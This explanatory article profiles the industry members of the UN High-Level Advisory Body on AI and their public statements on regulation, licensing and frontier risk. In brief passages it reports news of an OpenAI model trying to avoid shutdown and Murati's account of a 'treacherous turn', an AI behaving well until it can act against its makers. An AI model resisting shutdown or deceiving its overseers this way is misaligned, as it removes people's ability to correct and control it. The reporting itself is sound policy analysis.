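# Industry members of the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI

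## What was the UN advisory body on AI, and who held its industry seats?

The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI) was a group of 39 people who advised UN Secretary-General António Guterres on how countries might govern AI together. It sat for twelve months from 26 October 2023. The body published an interim report in December 2023 and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. The members included ministers, professors, digital-rights campaigners and a Franciscan friar.

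The body's five industry members, all employed by technology companies when Guterres appointed them, were James Manyika of Google, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, Mira Murati of OpenAI, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony and Nazneen Rajani of Hugging Face. Manyika also co-chaired the body with Carme Artigas, who was then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI. All five employers build, sell or distribute AI, so it matters how these members were chosen and on what terms they served.

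### Origin and mandate

Guterres first proposed the body in 2020, in the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*. He wanted a "multi-stakeholder" group, which in UN usage means one where companies, academics and campaigners sit beside governments. Unlike the eventual body, the proposed group was to have institutions as members, including "interested companies". DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Microsoft and OpenAI had already taken part in a UN round table on AI, according to the Roadmap's annex.

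Nothing came of it for three years. In July 2023, about eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Security Council held its first debate on AI. At that debate, Guterres (2023) announced in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* that he was convening the group as "a first step". He also welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN entity on AI, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one possible model, and said that private companies had a larger role in AI than in most other strategic technologies.

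The body's terms of reference, annexed to its final report, called for two documents. The first, due by the end of 2023, was a high-level analysis of options for international governance. The second, due by 31 August 2024, could detail the form and timetable of a new international agency. Aki Enkenberg, an official at Finland's foreign ministry, told TIME in September 2023 that the agency clause was a "hasty move" because nobody had yet checked whether existing UN bodies could do the work. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, denied that the wording biased the body towards recommending an agency.

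At the launch, Guterres set out three areas of work: international governance, a shared understanding of risks, and ways of using AI to speed up progress toward the UN's development goals (United Nations, *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The results were meant to inform the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders in September 2024, and the negotiations there on a Global Digital Compact. The final report came out nineteen days late but in time for the summit.

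The body could only advise; it could not make rules, inspect companies or bind governments. *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do* (Henshall, 2023) described it as having "little power itself", though it had a chance to shape what governments did next. The terms of reference narrowed its advice slightly by requiring it to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives" in the governance of AI. The terms do not explain what industry's prerogatives are, and it is odd to list them alongside those of states.

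A small secretariat in Gill's office supported the work, using donor money from outside the regular UN budget. The UN appealed for contributors to help pay for it on an early web page, *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*.

### How the UN chose the members

The UN sought candidates through a public call and a separate invitation to member states. The public call, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, ran until 31 August 2023. Anyone could nominate themselves or another expert, and the call listed industry as one of the backgrounds the UN would consider.

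Gill told TIME on 30 August that the public call had brought in more than 1,600 names and that he expected over 2,000 once governments had added theirs. His office would draw up a shortlist with input from other UN organisations, and Guterres would choose from it. The plan then was for 32 members, but Guterres appointed 38, roughly one in fifty nominees, with Gill as a thirty-ninth member and secretary. The United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* reports that the members came from 33 countries.

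The terms of reference required the membership to balance gender, age, region and expertise. Neither the call nor the published member lists show who nominated whom, so it is unclear whether any company nominated its own executive.

### The five industry members

The posts below come from the United Nations' launch-day list, *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023). Most career details come from the short biographies in its later list, *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*.

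James Manyika was a senior vice president of Google and its parent company Alphabet, with the title of president for research, technology and society. He has an Oxford doctorate focused on AI and robotics, and had led the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm. He was also vice chair of the committee that advises the US president on AI. The UN had appointed a co-chair from business before. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill*, Gill recalled that Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and the philanthropist Melinda Gates had chaired the Secretary-General's earlier panel on digital cooperation.

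Natasha Crampton, a lawyer from New Zealand, was Microsoft's first chief responsible AI officer. Her office wrote and enforced the company's internal rules on AI and contributed to debates about new laws, so her job was closer to the body's subject than any other industry member's. She had earlier been lead counsel to Microsoft's internal advisory committee on responsible AI.

Mira Murati, born in Albania, was OpenAI's chief technology officer and ran its research, product and safety teams. Under her leadership, OpenAI released ChatGPT, the language model GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E. She trained as an engineer and had worked on the Model X car at Tesla. Her UN biography mentions no post in public policy, and the most likely reason she was chosen is that she knew firsthand how the best-known AI systems of the day were made.

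Hiroaki Kitano was chief technology officer of Sony Group and ran its research companies. He won a leading prize for young AI researchers in 1993 and helped found systems biology, the study of living things as whole systems. He had been a member of the Japanese government's AI Strategy Council since May 2023. According to OIST, the Okinawa research university where he is an adjunct professor, he later co-chaired one of the body's working groups.

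Nazneen Rajani was a lead researcher at Hugging Face, which runs the main website where developers share AI models. She specialised in safety and alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend, and particularly in a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. She had previously led a research team at the software company Salesforce. She was the only one of the five who was not a senior executive.

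### Which companies and countries had a seat

Industry members held five of the 39 seats, about one in eight. Four of their companies were American and one was Japanese. Meta, Amazon, Apple, Nvidia and Anthropic had no seat, and neither did any European AI developer or Chinese company. Both members from China were academics.

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time, and *frontier risk* is the risk of severe, large-scale harm from such models, either because people misuse them or because people lose control of them. In October 2023 Google and OpenAI were training frontier models, and Microsoft was OpenAI's main financial backer. Sony and Hugging Face were not training frontier models. Anthropic was training them but had no seat on the body. The body used looser language for these ideas. Its final report refers to "uncontrollable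 or uncontainable AI systems" and signs of "superintelligence" when it discusses what might one day justify an international AI agency.

The launch list can mislead readers about nationality. The United Nations listed members by country of origin, so the industry members appear under Zimbabwe, New Zealand, Albania, Japan and India. None appears under the United States, where the list has Ian Bremmer, Vilas Dhar and Alondra Nelson. If the UN had counted the industry members by their employer's home country, the American total would have risen from three to seven. The number of countries would have fallen from 33 to 30, because Zimbabwe, New Zealand and Albania had no other member. The listing isn't false, since Manyika is Zimbabwean, and the body did get the African and Pacific voices it wanted. But his appointment counted towards regional balance while also bringing in an executive of an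 American company.

### Where the category blurs

"Industry member" refers to a person's job when appointed, and two of the five members changed jobs during the term. The launch list places Rajani at Hugging Face. The later United Nations list, which still places Murati at OpenAI, describes Rajani as founder and chief executive of Collinear AI, a start-up that helps businesses adopt openly available language models. The profile *Collinear AI* on the job site Welcome to the Jungle gives the company's founding year as 2023. If that is right, she started it either before joining the body or within about two months of joining. Either way, she owned a young AI business for part of the term, which gave her a more direct financial stake than a researcher's salary would.

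Murati's position at OpenAI changed twice during the body's term. In November 2023, when the body was less than a month old, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and she filled the post for a few days. On 25 September 2024, six days after the final report came out, she announced that she was leaving the company (O'Brien, 2024, *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving*). She had been there for six and a half years, according to *Mira Murati's departure leaves OpenAI with one fewer female exec* (Adamczyk and Ajemian, 2024). The body's term had a month left, but its main work was over, so in practice she served as an OpenAI executive throughout.

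Four other members had business interests without being company staff. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, sat as co-founder of a Cambridge research centre on existential risk; he also invests in start-ups and was once an investor director of DeepMind. Andreas Krause, a professor at ETH Zurich, co-founded LatticeFlow, which works on making AI trustworthy. Bremmer runs Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy. Sharad Sharma, of an Indian technology think tank, had made more than two dozen start-up investments. Including these four raises the number of members with a commercial interest from five to nine, and a stricter search would probably find more. Their ties were looser, since none of the four drew a salary from a large technology company, and Tallinn's public work has been mostly about the dangers of AI.

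### What "personal capacity" required

All the members served in their personal capacity and did not represent their employers. This was a change from the Roadmap, under which companies themselves would have joined. The distinction was easy to miss, and Business Standard's *United Nations creates 39-member advisory body to address AI governance* (2023), a Reuters story from launch day, counted Kitano, Murati and Crampton among "the executives representing technology companies".

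Under this rule, nothing Manyika signed committed Google, and on paper he didn't need Google's approval to sign it. The final report states in its opening pages that its wording implies no endorsement by any member's organisation, and that the text is a "majority consensus" which no member had to accept in every detail. Readers therefore can't assume that any given sentence reflects Microsoft's policy, or even Crampton's own opinion.

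The published terms of reference are about a page long and set few other requirements for members. They contain no rule on conflicts of interest, and they do not require members to disclose shareholdings or other financial ties, or to stand aside from discussions that involve their employer's business. The UN may have asked for declarations in private. The annex to the final report lists the members without their employers.

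A journalist raised the point the day before the launch. According to Henshall, a senior UN official replied that "impartiality will come about organically" once people with different interests sat at the same table. This argument has some merit, since 34 of the 39 members did not work for a technology company, but it is weaker on expertise. Guterres himself said at the launch that a handful of companies and countries held most of the expertise in AI, and a minister or a law professor may have trouble checking a technical point made by someone who runs a laboratory. Neither a balanced committee nor disclosure would remove that advantage, although with disclosure, outsiders would have known where to look for bias.

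UN member states set different rules for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member expert body they created after HLAB-AI recommended one. Its members, like HLAB-AI's, serve in a personal capacity. But the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when nominated, and to keep doing so for as long as they serve. The General Assembly appoints members from a list recommended by the Secretary-General, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The affiliation limit would have made no difference to HLAB-AI's industry members, who came from five separate companies. The disclosure rule would have applied to all of them, and to Tallinn, Krause, Bremmer and Sharma.

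## What have James Manyika and Natasha Crampton said about regulation and frontier risk?

Manyika and Crampton both explained their employers' approaches to AI as part of their jobs, so their own opinions are harder to identify than an engineer's would be. Both still work for the same companies. Manyika has talked about regulation for years, mostly in general terms. Microsoft published a detailed plan for licensing AI models five months before Crampton joined the body, but the plan was the company's, and her most recent interview was about other subjects.

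### Manyika's position on regulation

*James Manyika* (Nuwer, 2026), an interview for Scientific American, gives Manyika's current title as senior vice president for research, labs, technology and society at Google and Alphabet. In 2026 he became a founding member of the UN's AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include heads of government and company executives. He does not run Google's lobbying. In December 2024 he said at Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, that a colleague led public affairs and that he "only" dabbled in that side of the work.

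An audience member there asked whether anyone should believe technology bosses who say they would welcome more regulation. Manyika replied that he couldn't speak for the whole industry, but that Google had often called AI "too important not to regulate", and also too important not to regulate well. By "well" he meant that rules should address the harms people worry about and still allow the benefits. He took the same position with Bloomberg in autumn 2026. *We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he described oversight as a responsibility shared by industry, government and society, and said companies should not be left to handle it alone.

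Manyika's best-known line on regulation is a Google slogan. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in the Financial Times in January 2020 that AI was too important not to regulate, and he added the part about regulating well in a second article there in May 2023. The line is therefore good evidence of company policy but weak evidence of what Manyika would say if he worked somewhere else.

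Google has been more specific about regulation than Manyika has. In June 2023 it told the US Commerce Department that existing regulators should each handle AI in their own field, with advice from the government's standards institute, and it argued against a "Department of AI". In March 2025 it asked the White House for federal rules that would override state laws on frontier models. When asked directly about regulation at Chatham House, Manyika gave his two aims for it and an example about tuberculosis. He named no rule that he would support or oppose, so both advocates of strict licensing and sceptics of new laws could accept his answer.

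### The 2023 statement on extinction risk

Five months before the body began work, Manyika and Murati both signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. The one-sentence statement declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories on the first day, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

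The Center for AI Safety kept the AI extinction statement short because it thought experts found it hard to raise the most severe risks in public, and it wanted them to see how many others shared the concern. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, said in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19, and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

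The list includes Manyika under "AI Scientists" and Murati under "Other Notable Figures". Two other members of the UN body, Jaan Tallinn and the Chinese academic Yi Zeng, also signed. Microsoft's best-known signatories were Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, and Eric Horvitz, its chief scientific officer. Crampton, Kitano and Rajani are not among the prominent names at the head of the list, but they could still have signed, because the list is very long and the center kept adding to it. In Rajani's case, the trade site CIO Dive reported at the launch that nobody from Hugging Face had signed.

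Signing commits a person to very little, because the sentence gives no probability or date and proposes no remedy. A signatory could favour licensing, voluntary testing or more research. Their signatures do show that Manyika and Murati were willing to attach their names and job titles to the claim that extinction is a risk worth planning for, a claim many people in the field rejected at the time.

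### How Manyika's account of the danger has changed

In 2023 Manyika told the Washington Post that AI was an "amazing, powerful, transformational technology" and also that "bad things could happen". The news site Futurism called the second remark a convenient and meaningless position. That is a fair criticism of the remark, which could apply to any technology. A few months later he wrote a more hopeful article for Fortune, *People understand that AI will disrupt their lives* (Manyika, 2024), whose headline adds that people hope the disruption will be for the better.

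Manyika was more precise about AI's risks at Chatham House in December 2024. He listed systems that give wrong or unsafe answers, then misuse by "two people in a garage", terrorists, companies or governments, and then the slower changes AI might bring to education and work. He discussed loss of control separately, after an audience member asked about news that an OpenAI model had tried to avoid being shut down. Manyika said he didn't think the field was "anywhere close" to an existential danger, but that if there were even a 0.0001% (one in a million) chance of one, people should apply the precautionary principle and work on the problem now. He offered the figure as an illustration, not as his estimate.

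By autumn 2026, Manyika's emphasis had changed. He told Bloomberg that "the dangers have always been real" and that any risk of an existential crisis had to be taken seriously. Kanchwala does not report him saying this time that such a crisis is far off, although a short news item may have left that out. He also said, "Capability development should not outrun our ability to manage risks and complexities." He described the industry's real contest as "a race to get it right".

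The principle is Manyika's strongest statement on frontier risk. Taken literally, it would require a company to hold back a model whenever its safety methods had fallen behind, even if a competitor was about to release one. In the account, Kanchwala does not say who would judge whether that point had been reached, or whether a government should be able to enforce the principle. The line about the race was again close to Pichai's words, this time the headline of his May 2023 article, which called building AI responsibly the only race that matters.

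### Jobs and access for poorer countries

Manyika speaks in much more detail about work, which he studied for years at McKinsey. In a May 2026 Platformer interview, *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*, he rejected forecasts that AI would soon eliminate half of all jobs. He said some people had predicted two years earlier that this would happen within two years, and that time had passed. He offered to bet against anyone who made the same forecast for the next two years.

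Manyika's argument depends on the difference between a task and a job. AI can now do well over half of the tasks that people do at work, but the tasks within a job depend on one another, so a job can be automated only as fast as the task that is hardest to automate. He says fewer than one in ten occupations consist almost entirely of tasks that AI could take over. He expects some jobs to decline, others to grow and a larger number to change. When the interviewer, Casey Newton, asked how he could separate his views as a labour economist from his views as a Google executive, Manyika answered that as an AI researcher he expected rapid change, and as an economist he expected the economy to absorb it slowly. He still has a conflict of interest, since Google gains if the public is calmer about AI, but his view is close to what he published at McKinsey before he joined the company.

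Manyika worries about the help workers get when they have to change jobs. He told Platformer that American policy had failed the roughly four million people who lost work to Chinese imports, and he mentioned safety nets, support for retraining and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse-paid job. He also wants more teaching about AI and more investment in schools, science and infrastructure. These are the most concrete policies he has backed, and they all deal with AI's effects on society without restricting what developers may build.

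He talks about access just as often. At Davos in January 2026 he warned that the digital divide could become an AI divide (Business Today, *Google’s James Manyika warns about digital divide turning into AI divide*, 2026). In September he said that people in the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, were "a little bit more optimistic" about AI than people in the West (Capelouto, *Global South more optimistic about AI than the US, Google exec says*, 2026). His usual example is tuberculosis. He said at Chatham House that in much of the world 30 to 40% of people with the disease go undiagnosed, and that Google had worked on an AI test for it in Zambia and then India. He argues that for a patient with no doctor nearby, it is fair to compare the test with no diagnosis at all. As co-chair he had heard members from poorer countries call this the risk of "missed use".

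Manyika mostly proposes making AI tools widely available, and he cites Google's openly downloadable Gemma models and its research centre in Ghana. This suits Google, which wants users everywhere. He has also said that poorer countries are often shut out of developing AI and of deciding how to govern it, and cheaper products would not fix that.

### Crampton's work at Microsoft

Crampton is still Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. Her office maintains the company's internal rules, called the Responsible AI Standard, and reviews what Microsoft calls sensitive uses. A team has to report a project for review if the system could affect someone's legal position or access to important services, injure someone physically or psychologically, or threaten human rights. The office can then attach conditions or advise against going ahead.

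In June 2022 Crampton published the second version of the standard and explained it in a post. She wrote that laws had not caught up with AI's particular risks and that companies had a responsibility to act in the meantime. The same post announced that Microsoft, applying the standard, would withdraw face-analysis features that claimed to infer people's emotions, because experts doubted that a face shows emotion so reliably. The decision reflects her usual concern with the harm that a particular use of AI does to the people it affects. Microsoft added frontier risk to its published policy a year later.

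### Microsoft's plan to license AI models

Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* on 25 May 2023, five days before the extinction statement. Brad Smith, the company's president, wrote the foreword. Half of the document describes the internal programme that Crampton's office runs, and the other half is advice to governments. In that advice, Microsoft divides AI into three layers: the applications people use, the models underneath them, and the data centres where the models run. Courts and existing regulators would continue to handle applications. Microsoft proposed that a new agency license the most capable models and their data centres, so that a developer would need a government's permission before building or deploying them.

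The process would have gone roughly like this:

1. The law defines which models count as "highly capable". Microsoft suggested starting with the amount of computing power used in training. It admitted that this measure was imperfect and would not last, and that a test of what a model can actually do would be better but harder to write.
2. A developer notifies the regulator before it begins a large training run.
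3. The developer assesses the model for dangerous capabilities, and both its own staff and outside experts test it before release.
4. The developer releases the model under controls that match the level of risk, and goes on monitoring it afterwards.
5. The model runs only in licensed data centres, whose operators must meet security standards and know who their customers are.

Governments did not adopt licensing for advanced models. In September 2023 Smith told a Senate hearing that he supported a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that included such licences. Congress had not passed such a law when the UN body published its final report a year later. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included only the notification step. Developers of the largest models had to tell the government about their training runs and share safety test results, but did not need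 permission. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Voluntary rules in place of a licence

Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2025. It was one of sixteen companies that pledged to write such a framework at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The framework covers three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and advanced autonomy, which includes a model's ability to do AI research by itself. Microsoft first runs general tests on its most capable models for early signs of these abilities. If a model shows them, specialists examine it more closely and rate the risk as low, medium, high or critical. The company may deploy a model only if the risk is medium or below once safeguards are in place, and it promises to pause development if it cannot reduce a risk enough.

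Several of these steps match the conditions in the 2023 licensing plan. The important difference is that a regulator could have refused permission under the blueprint, while the framework leaves the decision to Microsoft executives, who also have commercial reasons to release the model. Microsoft can also rewrite the framework at any time. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct of September 2026, from the unit led by Mustafa Suleyman, is also voluntary.

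Outsiders can follow some of this through Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, which the company promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish every year. Crampton co-signed the introductions to the first two editions, published in May 2024 and June 2025. They describe how teams look for risks, test for them and respond, and how the sensitive-use reviews work. The reports are a useful guide to these procedures but weaker evidence that they work, because Microsoft chooses the cases and the measurements.

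### Crampton on AI sovereignty

Crampton gave her most recent substantial interview at the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva. Euronews published it on 15 July 2026 as *‘AI sovereignty doesn’t mean doing it alone,’ says Microsoft's AI responsibility chief* (2026). It covered data centres, the digital divide and the meaning of "AI sovereignty", a phrase governments use for not depending on foreign technology. *Microsoft’s AI Sovereignty Model Could Shape the Future of Government AI* (Allen, 2026) summarises her argument that a country is sovereign if it controls how AI is deployed and governed within its borders, even while using the best systems from abroad. In her view, those systems should fit local laws, languages and values, and translating from English is not enough. She also warned that the digital divide could grow into a larger AI divide, in nearly the same words that Manyika had used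 at Davos.

Allen rightly calls this a clever position for Microsoft. If sovereignty means control, a government can buy Microsoft's services and keep its sovereignty, but if it means ownership, the government has to build its own or buy from a domestic supplier. Microsoft was making a similar case in Europe. *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026), a progress report by two Microsoft executives, describes sovereignty in terms of customers keeping control over their data. This doesn't make Crampton wrong, since very few countries could train their own frontier model. But a country that uses a foreign company's model relies on that company to keep supplying it, and control over local settings would be little help if the supply stopped.

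Allen's summary has nothing about catastrophic misuse or loss of control, so Microsoft's position on frontier risk is much easier to document than Crampton's. Her office helped carry out the company's policy, and it is reasonable to guess that she agrees with most of it.

### Do large firms want rules that hurt their rivals?

Large companies may support regulation because smaller competitors cannot afford to comply with it, which is a form of regulatory capture. Four days after the UN body's launch, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said in the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. He also called burdensome licensing a bad idea.

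Microsoft's blueprint gives the accusation some support. Outside testing and high security cost about the same for a small developer as for a large one, so they are a heavier burden on the small developer. Monitoring after release is close to impossible for a model that anyone can download, which would have been a serious problem for developers who share their work through Hugging Face. A rule that the best models may run only in licensed data centres would help companies that already own secure ones, and Microsoft is among the largest of these companies.

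Defenders of licensing reply that the rules would apply only at the frontier. A start-up that builds an application on someone else's model would need no licence, and a company that can pay for a frontier training run can pay for tests. Microsoft's blueprint also asked governments to fund computing power for universities. The large companies did not agree among themselves either, since Google argued against a new AI agency within weeks of Microsoft proposing one.

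The reply works as long as the threshold stays at the frontier. The cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly, so a fixed threshold would catch smaller developers every year unless the regulator kept raising it. The reply also doesn't address the data-centre licence, where Microsoft's commercial interest was most direct. Whether licensing would make people safer depends more on the tests and the regulator than on the motives of whoever proposed it.

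Manyika is harder to accuse of regulatory capture, because he has not asked for a rule that would burden anyone. The doubt raised at Chatham House about whether companies mean what they say applies more to him. Gillian Tett, who chaired that event, also asked if he worried that so few companies controlled the technology. He attributed the concentration to the cost of computing and expected it to ease as researchers built smaller models and start-ups built on open ones. If he is right, a heavy licensing regime could slow the change he expects. He has not said whether he sees that as a reason to oppose one.

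## What have Mira Murati, Hiroaki Kitano and Nazneen Rajani said about regulation and frontier risk?

Murati, Kitano and Rajani all came to the UN body from technical jobs. Murati has said by far the most about how society should control AI. In 2023 she wanted governments to regulate AI and trusted OpenAI to release it carefully. By June 2026 she was running her own company, Thinking Machines Lab, and her main worry was how few people make the decisions about AI. Kitano and Rajani have left a clearer record of what they built and tested than of what they think the law should require.

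### Murati's calls for regulation at OpenAI

About two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, an interviewer asked Murati whether it was too soon for regulators to get involved. "It's not too early," she replied in TIME's *The Creator of ChatGPT Thinks AI Should Be Regulated* (2023). She called OpenAI "a small group of people" that needed much more input from regulators, governments and everyone else. That spring, O'Brien (2023) asked her in *OpenAi CTO Talks Shepherding ChatGPT* whether AI systems should be regulated. She said "absolutely", and that developers of large language models had already agreed among themselves on some basic safety standards but a lot more needed to happen.

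Murati was less supportive of a proposal to pause development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by her later UN colleague Jaan Tallinn, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work for six months on models more powerful than GPT-4. Murati told O'Brien that some of the risks in the letter were "completely valid", but that signing a letter was not an effective way to build safety mechanisms or coordinate companies. Within weeks she signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk. The two positions are compatible, since only the pause letter would have constrained OpenAI.

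Murati gave her fullest account of frontier risk three weeks before the UN body's launch, when Robison and Lev-Ram (2023), in *Who is Mira Murati?*, asked which one or two regulations she wanted most urgently. She said the most important thing was for people to understand the technology. She then suggested rules for AI built into infrastructure such as the electricity grid, and for models with "dangerous capabilities". Among these capabilities she included a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it can act against its makers. She said the closest comparison was nuclear weapons. She thought there was a small chance that AI would end civilisation, and that even a small chance made the risk "very much worth thinking about".

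Murati described loss of control more directly than Manyika or Crampton did in the same period. She was much less direct about remedies and did not say whether a regulator should license models, inspect laboratories or set limits on training.

Murati said at a Dartmouth College event in June 2024 that OpenAI had been "advocating for more regulation on the frontier models" and gave the government early access to new ones, according to Analytics India Magazine. Two months later, OpenAI wrote a letter opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans and test for catastrophic risks. The company said such rules should come from the federal government. Another executive signed the letter, so it is evidence of OpenAI's position rather than Murati's, but it does show that a company can call for regulation in general and still oppose a specific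 bill.

Murati also argued at Dartmouth that smarter AI could be safer, because more advanced systems are better at staying within the guardrails people set (Golec 2024, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*). She had told O'Brien a year earlier that a model has to understand a vague or high-level instruction before anyone can train it to follow one. This reasoning is plausible for ordinary mistakes, but greater capability makes the treacherous turn she had described to Robison and Lev-Ram worse, because in that case the system understands what people want and does something else.

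### The case for releasing models in steps

Murati's most developed idea at OpenAI was that a laboratory cannot make AI safe in isolation. It needs "contact with reality", as she told O'Brien, to find a system's weaknesses while the stakes are still low. Gradual release also gives the public time to learn what AI can do. She still holds this view, and said in 2026 that ChatGPT's most important effect had been to let people understand AI by using it instead of relying on what others told them.

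She described the process to Robison and Lev-Ram. OpenAI first considers the training data. Once it has a prototype, red-teamers try to make the system misbehave in the areas that most worry the company. OpenAI adds safeguards based on what they find, then checks the results again, because each fix can cause a new fault. She gave O'Brien the example of DALL-E, for which OpenAI changed the balance of women and men in the training images to reduce one bias but introduced another, because many of the images were sexual. New products start with strict limits, which the company loosens as it learns how people use the system.

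OpenAI had released a model in stages before. In 2019, when Murati already worked there, it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It published increasingly large versions over nine months, ending with the full model.

The weakness of this approach is that the laboratory has to guess correctly how big each step is. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be a small one. Murati called it a research preview, and OpenAI's staff were not especially impressed with it because they were already using GPT-4. She told Robison and Lev-Ram that the company's preparations "became completely irrelevant" within a few hours of the launch. Nothing terrible followed, but if OpenAI could misjudge public demand by that much, it could also misjudge a danger.

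Murati told Robison and Lev-Ram that the downside of competition between laboratories was "a race to the bottom on safety", and that each company had to resist the pressure. She said she was confident in OpenAI's incentive structure, in which a non-profit board controlled a business that capped its investors' returns. She also pointed to a team with "a ton of compute power" that worked on keeping very advanced AI under control. OpenAI disbanded that team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders resigned.

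### What Murati said in June 2026

Six weeks after Murati expressed confidence in OpenAI's structure, its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and asked her to fill in. She discussed that week with Emily Chang of Bloomberg on 4 June 2026, in her first major media appearance in about eighteen months. In CEOInterviews' transcript, *Thinking Machines' Murati on AI's Next Chapter* (2026), she says she gave the board feedback when it asked and stands by it. She then came to see its decision as potentially catastrophic for the company and worked to hold the staff together. Without her, she said, OpenAI would quite likely have "imploded". She regretted not asking harder questions about the transition, for which the board had no plan.

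Chang asked whether people should trust the leaders of AI companies, including Altman. Murati avoided judging him and said that governance "should not hinge on one person". People with good intentions still make mistakes, so she wanted checks and balances, transparency and better ways of making decisions. She thought the public debate focused too much on leaders' characters. *Mira Murati steps back into the spotlight, carefully* (2026) reports that she repeatedly raised the concentration of important decisions among too few people across the industry. Dina (2026), in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*, summarised her complaint as too few structural checks.

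OpenAI's board was a structural check, and in November 2023 it used its strongest power by dismissing the chief executive, a decision that lasted five days. Murati's story suggests that a formal right to dismiss a chief executive is not enough if staff and investors can reverse the dismissal and the board cannot explain itself. She did not draw that lesson explicitly, and the published accounts of the interview do not report her proposing any particular law, regulator or form of company board.

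Murati also told Chang that people should stay involved while AI systems work. Most current systems receive a typed request and then work on it without taking in anything else. Thinking Machines is developing "interaction models", which take in sound, video and text continuously, in slices of 200 milliseconds, so that a person can interrupt or correct them. She compared the arrangement to a tandem bicycle. When Chang asked whether people would eventually not be needed, Murati said the more durable path was to keep them in the loop "for as long as we can" (CEOInterviews' *Mira Murati on AI safety*).

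The News International's *Former OpenAI CTO returns after 18 months with warning for AI industry* (2026) reports that Murati thinks neither doom nor glory is settled and that people can still shape the future. She warned that things would turn out worse if people gave up control too soon.

Murati had said much of this before. She told TIME in 2023 that too few people were involved, and had told Robison and Lev-Ram that AI could go very well or very badly. But whom she trusts to control it has changed. In 2023 she trusted a careful company working with government regulators. In 2026 she told Chang that safety need not depend on "an authority" giving its stamp of approval, and that people should have the tools and information to judge for themselves. This works better for some risks than for others, because a user can decide whether a chatbot gives good advice but cannot judge whether a stranger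 will use the same model to attack a hospital's computers.

Murati's new position also suits her business. Thinking Machines is a small challenger to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it gains if customers worry about concentration and want AI they can control themselves. Still, her concern is hard to dismiss as marketing, because she saw the industry's best-known governance failure from the inside.

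### Thinking Machines since the interview

The fullest statements since June have come from Thinking Machines, without Murati's signature. *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026), published on 10 July, turns her preference for human involvement into an economic argument. The company argues that much useful knowledge is local and unwritten, like a chef's sense of a new recipe, and changes as people work. A few centrally trained models cannot collect it all, for the same reason that central planners could not run an economy well, so the company wants many models that their users shape. It accepts that chess and mathematics are exceptions, because their rules are fixed and fully visible, and notes that AI already solves long-standing mathematical problems on its own.

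This argument is more about usefulness than safety. If AI systems learned to pick up local knowledge by working inside firms, that would weaken the economic reason for keeping people involved but not the safety reason.

Five days later Thinking Machines released Inkling, its first model trained from scratch. Inkling is an *open-weight* model, which means anyone can download its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and run or alter it. In 2023 Murati had told O'Brien that GPT-4 was "certainly not open source", offering this as evidence of OpenAI's caution. The two decisions need not conflict, because many models stronger than GPT-4 were freely available by 2026. Axios suggests that her company may decide case by case, releasing weights when the risks look manageable.

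### Kitano and the AI scientist

Kitano has spent years working toward AI with far more independence than Murati would like. In 2016 he proposed building, by 2050, an AI system that can make Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries with a high degree of autonomy. He later called this the Nobel Turing Challenge, in part after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. Kitano asks whether an AI scientist would come to resemble a very good human one or do science in an entirely different way.

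Kitano argues that scientists can read only a tiny part of what others publish, misread some of it, and prefer ideas that fit what they already believe. An AI scientist would instead generate enormous numbers of hypotheses and test as many as possible, with robots doing the laboratory work. It would not need a person's instinct for which questions matter. Kitano works on parts of this at OIST, where one of his projects uses AI and robots to automate the analysis of gut bacteria and genomes.

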